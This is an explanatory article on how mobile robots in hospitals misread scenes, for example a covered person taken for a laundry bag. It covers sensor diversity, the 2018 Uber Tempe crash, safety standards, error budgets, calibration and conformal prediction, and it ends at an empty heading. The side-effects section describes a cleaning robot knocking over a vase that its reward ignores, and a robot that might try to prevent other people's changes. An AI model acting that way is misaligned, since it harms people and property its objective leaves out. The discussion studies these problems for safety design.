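# Sensor redundancy for mobile robots among people: how extra cameras, viewpoints and sensor types guard against a misread scene

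## How a robot comes to misread a scene

Sensor redundancy in a mobile robot means having more than one way to check the same fact about its surroundings, usually whether a person is there. Hospital delivery carts, floor-cleaning machines and guide robots move through spaces they share with people. Their software turns sensor data into a situation summary, a current statement of what and who is around the robot, and the robot uses this summary, not the raw images, to choose its next action. If the summary lists a bag where a person is lying, the planning software can work correctly and still choose a bad action. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that the 238 suppliers in the federation's yearly sample sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500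 for transport and logistics.

A delivery robot driving along a hospital corridor at night might encounter a person lying still on the floor under a blanket, and its camera software might label the heap a laundry bag. This mistake is easy to make because laundry bags are found in hospital corridors and the blanket hides the head, shoulders and limbs that would identify a person.

A channel is one path from a sensor through its processing to a reading of the scene, so a camera with its recognition software is one channel and a radar with its own software is another. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel on this robot misses a person who is present in 1 of 100 encounters and raises a false alarm, reporting a person who is not there, in 2 of 100 scenes without one. If the robot drives at 1 m/s and meets 20 people an hour, it would overlook somebody about once every five hours with a single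 channel. Nearly all of those people are on their feet and can step aside, but the person under the blanket cannot, and there is no reason to think that the average miss rate applies to a covered body in the dark.

### From image to action

Robots differ in their software, but they process a scene in much the same order. A sensor records, a detector picks out objects, a classifier names them, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. The results go into the situation summary, which the robot uses to select an action. *Situation Assessment Through Multi-Modal Sensing of Dynamic Environments* (Badii, Khan and colleagues, 2014) describes such a system for two assistive robots, a walking-therapy machine and a robot that follows a human co-worker. The software first assembles a context (where the robot is, which objects and people are near it), then infers a situation from events within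 a short time window, and then picks an action. The sensors then record how the action changed the surroundings.

In the corridor, the robot can lose information before any software runs. At night, its camera records little contrast between a grey blanket and a grey floor. A thermal camera needs no light, but objects can still block its view. *TaFall* (2026), which detects falls from low-resolution thermal images, may fail to find a person when surrounding objects hide much of the body, especially late in a fall, when the person is near the ground.

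The robot must next decide whether the recorded data contain a body on the floor. Some systems use height for this, but the threshold is hard to set. *Vision-Based Fallen Person Detection for the Elderly* (2017) gives the example of a stereo camera on a mobile robot. A kneeling person's centre of gravity is easily below 1.2 m, so a high threshold counts people as fallen when they are not. If the threshold is too low, the system misses people who have fallen, partly because the camera captures the floor around a body but not beneath it.

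If the detector does find the heap, the classifier gives it one of the labels the developers provided, along with a confidence score. When the only labels are person, bed, trolley and bag, and the training images showed people mostly standing or sitting, "bag" may well be the nearest fit.

The tracker joins detections from successive frames into a track, which represents one object with a position and a speed. Even a correct label can be lost at this step. Suppose the camera picked up an uncovered hand from the far end of the corridor, and the software labelled the heap a person. A nurse then pushes a bed across the robot's view, and the tracker deletes the track after two seconds without a detection. When the heap reappears, the hand is out of sight, so the software starts a new track and labels it a bag.

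The situation summary contains one line, "laundry bag, stationary, left side of the corridor". It leaves out the image, and it also leaves out the second-ranked label, "person", unless the designers chose to keep it. The robot then applies its rules for bags to the heap. It may pass with a few centimetres to spare, nudge the heap aside if the designers allowed that for soft obstacles, or log an obstruction and drive on.

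A low-level reflex can prevent the worst of this. On the follower robot of Badii and colleagues, a separate hardware module checks laser-scanner data from a rectangle in front of the robot and stops it just before it hits an obstacle, without having to identify the obstacle. Such a reflex would keep the delivery robot from running into the person on the floor, but it would not make the robot fetch a nurse.

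### Four ways for the summary to be wrong

It matters where along the chain the person disappears, because the remedies differ.

A channel may detect nothing even when something is there. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) compares the sensor vendor's own detector with a new one on radar data from a person lying still on the floor. Both detectors found the person in frame 9 of 1,232, but in frame 579 only the new one placed anything where the person lay. The sensor and the person were the same for both detectors, so the fault was in the processing, and the definition of a channel therefore has to include its software.

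The laundry bag is a different kind of error. The software detected the heap and located it correctly but gave it the wrong name.

The software can also recognise an object correctly but misjudge its position. For example, it might recognise the person in the camera image and use the line where the body meets the floor to estimate the distance. If the lower edge of the blanket merges with the floor in the dark, the software could mistake a higher line in the image for that edge and overestimate the distance by a metre. At 1 m/s, the robot would then have one second less to stop than its planner calculates.

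The passing bed caused a memory error, in which the software dropped a label it had first assigned correctly. Extra sensors do little to prevent such errors if they all feed the same tracker.

### Getting a second opinion

Two identical cameras side by side are redundant, since either can detect a person in the corridor, but both fail when the lights go out. When one cause makes several channels fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The usual defence is diversity, which means using redundant channels that differ in sensor, position, software or training data, so that they are less likely to fail together. Nuclear engineers use the word in the same way. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists working principles, physical methods, manufacturers and design teams among the attributes that can differ between redundant systems.

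The easiest way to check a first look is to look again from the same place. This helps when the first look failed because of something temporary, such as motion blur or someone's leg in the way. Earlier frames can also contain information that the current one lacks. *TaFall* uses previously recorded movement to keep estimating a person's balance after objects have begun to hide the body. But that requires a sensor that was recording during the fall. The delivery robot arrives afterwards, so every frame it takes from the same place shows the same blanket.

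A robot can observe a scene from a second viewpoint (a sensor's position and direction) by driving to a new position or using another camera already there. *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017) describes a robot that combined a single-view detector with a map of the environment and views from many positions. This reduced false positives. The error in the corridor, however, is a missed detection, which a new viewpoint corrects only if it reveals a telling detail, such as a foot or a face.

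The robot can also use another modality, or physical kind of sensing, such as visible light, heat, laser ranging, radar or ultrasound. Radar works in darkness too deep for a camera, but it may give the robot less information about what is there. In the floor-occupancy experiment, a frame counted as a hit when a detection overlapped the marked box where the person lay. Such a hit shows only that something at that spot reflects radio waves, as a full laundry bag might.

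### The Tempe collision

Good sensors can help little when the later steps go wrong, as a road accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

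The car was using three types of sensor: a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) on the roof, eight radars, and a set of cameras. It reported no sensor failure during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its label for her repeatedly, but never labeled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
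| 5.2 | other (lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle (lidar) | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle (lidar) | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle (lidar) | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle (lidar) | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other (lidar) | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
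| 1.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the design choice that made the predicted paths wrong. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. So a woman walking steadily across the road appeared several times as a new, stationary object, and whenever a class lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software predicted that she would move along the lane like traffic. The class "other" had no goal, and the software treated such an object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Even classifying her as a pedestrian would not have fully solved the problem, because the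 design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But if that classification had stayed constant, the software could have projected her path from her observed speed.

The car had room to stop, since it was about 107 m away when radar first detected the pedestrian and needed roughly 41 m to stop from 44 mph at the braking limits Uber had set for the software. Having different sensors gave the car more time, because she becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. But although the sensors detected her for more than five seconds, for most of that time the situation summary listed her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, on a path that did not cross the car's.

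A built-in braking delay made the late recognition worse. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then, hard braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car was doing 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures among the contributing factors.

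The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and might have helped. It was switched off whenever Uber's software drove, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation made the generous assumption that the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's system had its own connection to the brakes, so the changing labels in Uber's software would not have affected it.

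After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, removed the one-second delay, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It then ran the sensor data from the original drive through a later version of the software. Uber told the NTSB that this version would have correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 88 m, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The later version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much the tracking fix contributed.

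## What the robot must avoid: injury, damage and disturbance

Uber delayed its car's braking because it feared how the car would react to false alarms. Hospital robot designers face the same conflict at walking pace. If the robot stops for every heap on the floor, it gets in the way of nurses and beds, but if it drives on too readily, it will eventually hit someone. The situation summary is meant to help the robot avoid both mistakes.

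For that purpose, the summary only has to get right every difference that would change the robot's next action. It must distinguish a laundry bag from a person, because the robot should keep further away from a person, never push one, and alert a nurse if the person is lying on the floor. It need not show whether the heap is a laundry bag or a rolled-up mattress, as long as the robot would steer around either in the same way.

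### From injury to nuisance

The table lists what can go wrong in the corridor, roughly from worst to mildest.

| Outcome | How it could happen | Misreading that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury by contact | The robot drives into someone or traps a foot against the wall | Person missed, labelled a movable object, or placed too far away |
| Injury by entanglement or a fall | A wheel catches a drip line; someone trips over the robot | Thin object missed; walking person's path predicted wrongly |
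| Delayed help | The robot passes a patient who has fallen | Person labelled an object |
| Damage | The robot hits a glass door or spills its load in a hard stop | Glass read as free space; false alarm |
| Blocking | The robot stands in a doorway while a bed waits | False alarm; moving bed recorded as stationary |
| Startling | The robot comes up close behind someone | Person's facing direction wrong or unknown |
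| Crowding | The robot drives between two people who are talking | Group recorded as two unrelated people |
| Filming | The camera records a nurse washing a patient | Private scene recorded as an ordinary one |

One wrong label, such as "bag" for the person under the blanket, can lead to several of these outcomes. Delayed help is the only one where the robot does not cause the harm, since a cart without a camera would not have fetched a nurse either. Machine-safety rules mainly cover harm the machine causes, so the hospital and the manufacturer largely have to decide between themselves whether the robot must raise the alarm.

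The ranking also depends on the situation. A robot in a doorway usually delays people by a few seconds, but the consequences can be far worse for a patient whose bed is stuck behind it on the way to an operating theatre.

### Measuring disturbance

Researchers in social navigation, the study of how robots should move among people, have tried to quantify polite behaviour. Many start from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) divided the space around a person into four zones: intimate (up to about 0.45 m), personal (to 1.2 m), social (to 3.6 m) and public (beyond that). These distances are only a starting point for robots, because Hall observed how far people keep from each other, and his subjects were mostly middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States.

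These distances are also sometimes impossible to keep. If a person is standing in the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide passes about 35 cm from the person's shoulder even with its side against the wall. That is well inside the intimate zone. A robot held to a fixed minimum distance would get stuck there and block the corridor. It has to slow down or wait its turn instead, and to choose between these it must determine whether the person is walking, waiting or unable to move.

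Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, list eight principles for such choices. Among them are safety, comfort, politeness and legibility, which means that people can tell what the robot is about to do. The usual measurements cover only part of this:

- For personal space, experimenters record the closest distance to a person, or the share of the run during which the robot keeps a set distance.
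- For blocking, they can compare a person's walking time and detour with the same walk without a robot, or count how long the robot stands still without making progress.
- For startling, they mostly ask. The Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, has people rate their state on scales such as anxious to relaxed and quiescent to surprised.

A questionnaire works in a laboratory, but few patients will fill one in during the middle of the night. Distances between the robot and people are easier to collect, but this requires knowing where the people were. In a laboratory, ceiling cameras can record their positions. If a hospital relies on the robot's own log, the log shows no violation of personal space when the robot comes too close to a person it recorded as a bag, so the worst misreadings would improve the robot's score.

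In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 safety studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while far fewer examined social and ethical aspects such as trust and whether people feel safe.

### Side effects

AI safety researchers call it a side effect when a robot changes its surroundings in a way that its task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase, because anything left out of the objective has a weight of zero. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but no one can list everything in a building that a robot should leave alone.

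The paper therefore discusses penalties for change in general, but it is difficult to choose what to compare the outcome with. If the outcome is compared with the room as it was at the start, the robot is also penalised for changes that other people make, and it may try to prevent them. It is better to compare the outcome with the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) refined the idea with a measure called relative reachability, which penalises the robot for losing the ability to bring about situations that it otherwise could have. The penalty is close to zero for sliding a laundry bag 30 cm, since the robot can slide it back, but large for breaking a vase.

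A robot computes any such penalty from its own description of the scene. If its situation summary lists a heap on the floor as a "laundry bag", pushing the heap 30 cm counts as a small, reversible change, even if the heap is a patient with a broken hip. The penalty makes the robot careful only with things it has recognised. It also gives the robot no reason to fetch help, because doing nothing is the baseline for measuring side effects and so incurs no penalty.

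### How a hazard becomes a requirement

Machine builders work through hazards one at a time. IFA (2017), a guide to the ISO 13849-1 standard for safety-related control systems from the German Social Accident Insurance's occupational-safety institute, describes the procedure. Designers first identify a hazard, such as the robot striking a person, and estimate the risk. They then try to remove the hazard by design, for instance with a lighter robot or a lower speed. They add protective measures against the remaining risk and warn users about any risk those measures leave.

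A protective measure that depends on the control system is a safety function, and designers must specify it exactly. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what the specification must contain, including a title, the event that triggers the function, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, and the required performance level. For the delivery robot, the reaction would be a protective stop, which prevents contact with a person or object.

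The trigger for stopping is harder to choose. If the robot stops only for people in its path, it depends on a classifier to recognize them. Stopping for anything inside a zone in front of the robot, as the follower robot's laser reflex does, needs no classifier and is much easier to verify, but the robot then also stops for every real laundry bag in the zone.

The performance level specifies how reliably the control system must carry out the function. ISO (2023) does not set the level for particular applications. Where no product standard sets it either, designers can use a decision tree that asks whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long (for example, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether they can still avoid the accident.

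Suppose the delivery robot is heavy enough to break bones, so it could cause irreversible injury. It meets somebody every three minutes on average, which counts as frequent, but people on their feet can usually step aside. These answers lead to level d. The person under the blanket cannot move away, which would raise the requirement to level e if such encounters were frequent. They are rare, so the tree again leads to level d.

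The levels run from a to e, and each covers a range of average probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d covers 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. At the upper end, one robot would have a dangerous failure about once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation, and a fleet of 100 robots would have one about every 14 months.

Designers often reach level d with an architecture called Category 3, which in practice means two channels. In this standard, a channel runs all the way from the sensor to the brakes. As IFA explains, a single fault must not disable the safety function, and the system must detect such a fault whenever reasonably practicable. Some faults can still go unnoticed, and several together may disable the function. Designers must also take measures against common-cause failures and score at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist. A single channel with automatic self-tests,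 called Category 2, can also reach level d.

The checklist in the 2015 edition of the standard does not require sensor diversity. Using different technologies or physical principles earns 20 points, but a design with two identical sensors can still earn up to 80 and pass.

The performance level also covers little of the risk that a camera will mistake a covered person for a laundry bag. Its figure describes faults in the control system, such as a broken wire, a stuck relay or a dead processor. Designers handle software faults separately, through rules for development and testing, and don't assign them a failure rate. A camera channel that makes this mistake may have neither kind of fault, since every component works and the program runs as written. A robot can therefore meet level d and still misread 1 person in 100.

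Functional safety aims to limit danger from faults in a control system. A separate discipline, safety of the intended functionality, covers systems that work as built but perceive or decide wrongly. ISO published its main standard, ISO 21448, in 2022 for road vehicles. The standard has developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. Robot designers can borrow this method, but the standard does not cover robots such as hospital carts.

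### Standards and laws in December 2026

Which documents apply depends largely on who can be near the robot. An ISO working draft on requirements common to all robots treats an industrial environment as a workplace that the public cannot freely enter, so a corridor with patients and visitors does not count as one.

ISO 13482, a standard for service robots first published in 2014, is the closest fit for the delivery robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, has clauses on collisions, object sensing and autonomous decisions. It also covers some kinds of disturbance, with clauses on mental stress and on people's awareness of the robot. It gives less attention to damage because its scope is "limited primarily to human safety".

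The draft excludes robots faster than 20 km/h, medical devices, and driverless industrial trucks and cleaning robots that have their own standards. The delivery robot travels at 1 m/s (3.6 km/h), well below the speed limit. Its manufacturer still has to determine whether it is a service robot or a driverless truck, and the floor-cleaning machine in the same corridor may come under another standard.

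ISO registered the final draft of the second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and in June 2026 its page for the standard still showed the draft in the approval phase. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar advertisement from the testing company Intertek, refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", but that does not establish that ISO has published the new edition, so only the 2014 edition's publication is certain.

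Intertek also names UL 3300 as a North American requirement. This published standard covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots.

Two well-known families of industrial standards are poorly suited to a robot in a corridor. The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, typically arms in a factory. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes service robots that the public can reach, healthcare uses, and the mobility of robots on mobile platforms. The Robot Report notes that the United States has adopted both parts of ISO 10218 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

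ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers mobile robots, but according to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, it is meant mainly for industrial settings where people have been trained to work with the robots. Hospital patients have not. Part 1, for manufacturers, dates from 2020 and was reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes. Part 2, from 2023, covers adapting robots to a particular site. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3, 2026) published Part 3, for organisations that use the robots, on 23 April 2026. Part 3 includes managing changes to the site. A hospital could do this too, for example by reviewing the robot's risk assessment if staff start leaving laundry bags in a corridor that used to be clear.

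IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers sensors that protect people. The draft of ISO 13482 lists it as a normative reference. It addresses how well a sensor detects people under the conditions of use, such as poor light, as well as whether its electronics fail.

European law is broader than ISO 13482 in some respects but narrower on stress. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, protects people's health and safety and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property, so it can cover a broken glass door. In Certifico's copy of the text, the passage on ergonomics concerns the operator's discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress, so it does not cover a visitor whom the robot startles.

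The regulation also provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the farm-machinery association CEMA, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. An alert could bring a nurse to the person on the floor, but only if something in the situation summary triggers it.

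The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, the European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028. These requirements cover matters such as risk management, training data and the reporting of serious incidents.

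*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. Such a system will count as high-risk only if it serves as a safety component or could endanger people by failing, and the machine also belongs to a category that the regulation lists for third-party assessment. The British government expects few machines to meet both conditions for now.

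### An error budget for the corridor

None of these performance levels sets a limit for missed people, but the upper end of level d makes a convenient target. Suppose the designers want the robot to miss at most 10⁻⁶ people an hour. It meets 20 people an hour, so the budget for each encounter is

10⁻⁶ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁸,

or one miss in 20 million encounters. A single channel in the example misses 1 person in 100, which is 200,000 times too many. Closing a gap of this size by improving one camera is hardly realistic, and this is the main attraction of adding channels.

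The target is stricter than it needs to be if the aim is only to prevent injuries, because most misses do no harm. Somebody whom the robot has overlooked may be standing to one side, may step out of the way, or may get a harmless bump. The designers can include this in the calculation:

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate × share of misses that end in injury.

If 1 miss in 100 ended in injury, the robot could miss 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the people it meets and still cause no more than 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour. The single camera channel's miss rate would then be 2,000 times the limit instead of 200,000 times. A laser scanner that stops the robot before contact further reduces the share of misses that end in injury. If the scanner failed in only 1 of every 1,000 cases in which a miss would otherwise end in injury, the permitted miss rate would rise to 5 × 10⁻³, and the camera channel's miss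 rate would be only twice the limit.

These discounts are easy to overestimate. The share of misses that end in injury depends on whom the robot misses, and those people are not a random sample. If many of them are like the person under the blanket, the share is much higher than 1 in 100. The scanner may also have trouble detecting that person, since a thin arm on the floor can lie below its laser's scanning plane. Neither discount applies to delayed help, because the robot fails to alert the nurse every time it mistakes a fallen patient for a bag and drives on.

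## What one probabilistic classifier can and cannot tell the robot

The delivery robot's camera channel misses people far more often than the error budget allows. Its classifier also gives each label a confidence. If that confidence always dropped when the label was wrong, the robot could slow down or call a nurse in those cases. In the corridor, the classifier labels the heap "bag" with a confidence of 0.97, but the risk that this label is wrong may be far higher than the implied 3%.

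### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that classifies images ends with one number for each class, a score for how well the image fits that class. The usual way to turn these scores into probabilities is the softmax function:

probability of a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes.

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. It is always positive, and it turns small differences between scores into large ratios. With three classes, the heap might get these values:

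| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| bag | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.97 |
| person | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.02 |
| trolley | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.01 |

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −1.0, −4.8 and −5.4 would give the same three probabilities. An image that fits all three classes badly can therefore produce the same 0.97 as an image that fits "bag" well.

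### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large networks of the time were usually overconfident. Their experiments suggest that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty for error by raising the network's confidence, and that this extra confidence carries over to new images, making the network overconfident on them.

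The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the images:

ECE = sum over bins of (images in bin ÷ all images) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose the robot's developers test the classifier on 1,000 images, and the predictions fall into three bins:

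| Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.97 | 736 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| 150 | 0.74 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The ECE is 0.05. In the top bin, where the heap belongs, 8% of the labels are wrong instead of 3%.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction in which developers divide all scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best fits images kept out of training. At a temperature of 2, the heap's probabilities become 0.79 for bag, 0.12 for person and 0.09 for trolley. In one test, Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, and the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

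Dividing by a temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the top label for the heap is still "bag". The correction helps only if the robot uses the probabilities themselves, for example by treating every heap with a "person" probability above 0.10 as a possible person.

Even perfect calibration describes a group of images, not the one in front of the robot. Suppose a better classifier gets 776 of the 800 images in the top bin right, which exactly matches the stated confidence of 97%. If the test set contains ten covered people and all ten are among the 24 errors, the classifier is wrong about every covered person even though the bin is perfectly calibrated.

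### Darkness and other unfamiliar inputs

The temperature is right only for images like those used to choose it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the test images differed from the training images. Engineers call such images out-of-distribution inputs, and an image of a corridor at night is one example if the developers took their pictures by day.

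In darkness, a classifier's confidence can be far from its actual accuracy. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small robot car whose network predicted from one camera image whether the car would still be safely on its track a short time later. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) in darkness was 0.365, and ordinary temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.305. Their own method lowered it to 0.165 by raising the temperature when an image looks unfamiliar and averaging the predictions for several slightly altered copies of the image.

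The researchers measured unfamiliarity with a second network that compresses each image and rebuilds it. It had learned from normal driving, so it rebuilt unfamiliar images poorly. They scored the rebuilding error with the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen dark image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A useless signal scores 0.5. The rebuilding error scored 0.90, while the safety predictor's own confidence scored 0.53, so low confidence was almost no help in detecting that the lights were out.

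In darkness, the classifier's AUROC for telling safe from unsafe situations fell from 0.94 to 0.68. Adjusting the temperature can lower the classifier's confidence, but it cannot restore the AUROC because it does not recover information the camera failed to record.

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs also raise false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways to detect when a robot is about to fail at a task. In tests with a changed camera, two out-of-distribution detectors caught at least 99% of the failures, but they also raised alarms in 68% and 78% of the successful runs. On real robots, the false alarm rates were 51% and 60%. A delivery robot with such a detector would stop or call for help on most of its trips through a dark ward, whether or not anyone was on the floor.

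In a well-lit corridor, the detector might instead fail to trigger when it should. A person completely covered by a blanket can look like an ordinary heap of laundry, and then the image isn't unusual enough to trigger it.

### Base rates and missing classes

A classifier also learns how common each class was in training. Suppose the training images showed 20 laundry bags for every person lying on the floor. In this corridor, staff clear the laundry in the evening, so at night the robot finds only two bags for every person on the floor. Compared with bags, people are ten times as common as in training. If bags and people otherwise look the same as before, the developers can correct for this by multiplying the probability of "person" by ten and rescaling:

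0.20 ÷ (0.97 + 0.20 + 0.01) = 0.17.

After the correction, the probability that the same image shows a person is 17% instead of 2%. If people on the floor are rarer than in the training data, the correction lowers the probability, and the uncorrected classifier raises too many false alarms. The hospital may not know how many heaps turn out to be people, because such cases are rare and nobody counts the heaps that turn out to be bags.

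The class list causes a different problem. If the classes are person, bag and trolley, softmax divides the whole probability among those three even when the object is a rolled-up mattress. Developers can add an "other" class, as Uber did, but they then need training images of many different things and have to decide how the robot should respond to them.

### The same mistake in every frame

Some classification errors are intermittent. Simon Burton, then a safety expert at Bosch, gave an example in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). A network might rate an object in one video frame as 83% pedestrian, then rate it as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign in the next, almost identical frame. A robot can smooth out such jumps by considering several frames together.

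The blanket causes an error that persists from frame to frame. If the classifier relies on folds of cloth to recognise laundry, it finds them in every image. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 50 images during a five-second approach, perhaps all labelled "bag" with a confidence of 0.97. Because the same folds affect every image, the 50 error risks of 3% can't be multiplied as if each frame failed independently. Multiplying them would give about 10⁻⁷⁶ and wrongly suggest that a mistake is practically impossible.

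Developers can train a robot to recognise recurring errors they already know about. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes software for a four-legged robot that reads gauges. The software separates known failures, such as systematic misreadings, from unfamiliar inputs, so the robot can respond differently to each. To train the delivery robot this way, someone would first have to notice the problem with blankets and collect examples of it.

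### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure, which for the delivery robot might go like this:

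1. The developers collect a calibration set, say 999 labelled corridor images that they did not use for training. They choose an acceptable error rate, here 1%.
2. For each image, they compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The score is close to 1 when the classifier was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990 as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.985.
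4. For a new image, the software returns every label whose own score is at most 0.985, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.015.

The set for the heap contains "bag" (0.97) and "person" (0.02) but not "trolley" (0.01). This set is much more useful than "bag" alone, because the robot can keep its distance from anything that might be a person. But with a threshold of 0.96, the software would have returned only "bag".

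The guarantee is that, for a new image from the same source as the calibration set,

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − chosen error rate.

It requires no assumption about the classifier or what the images look like. If the classifier is poor, the sets become large, and a robot that gets "bag, person or trolley" for every object learns nothing from them.

The probability is an average over all new images. If covered people appear in 1 of 200 scenes in the corridor, the software can leave "person" out of the set for every one of those scenes and still meet its 99% guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, make the same point about a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

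A guarantee for each individual scene would be better, but mathematicians have proved that no method can usefully provide one without further assumptions. As *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) recounts, when inputs vary continuously, as sensor data do, any method with such a guarantee has to return sets too broad to be useful. Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, that the error rate holds within every group above a minimum size. For predictions of a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, they proved that no method can do much better than tightening the overall error rate in proportion to that minimum size. In the corridor, this approach would need an overall error rate of 1 in 20,000 to guarantee a rate of 1% in every group that makes up at least 1 in 200 scenes. The calibration set would need at least 19,999 images. With fewer, the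 position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the software has to return every label.

Developers can partly work around this by calibrating each class separately and making "covered person" a class of its own. With at least 99 pictures of covered people, they can guarantee that the set includes this label for 99% of such people on average. This will probably cause more false alarms, because a threshold loose enough to include the hard cases will also add "covered person" to the sets for many real laundry bags.

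No version of the guarantee automatically holds when the setting changes. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of someone who collects calibration images in the morning but uses the system in the afternoon, when the light is different and more people are eating lunch. Developers can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new conditions, but only if they know how the conditions have changed and have some such images. Reweighting can't correct for dark corridors, for example, if the calibration set doesn't include any.

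### How vision-language models do

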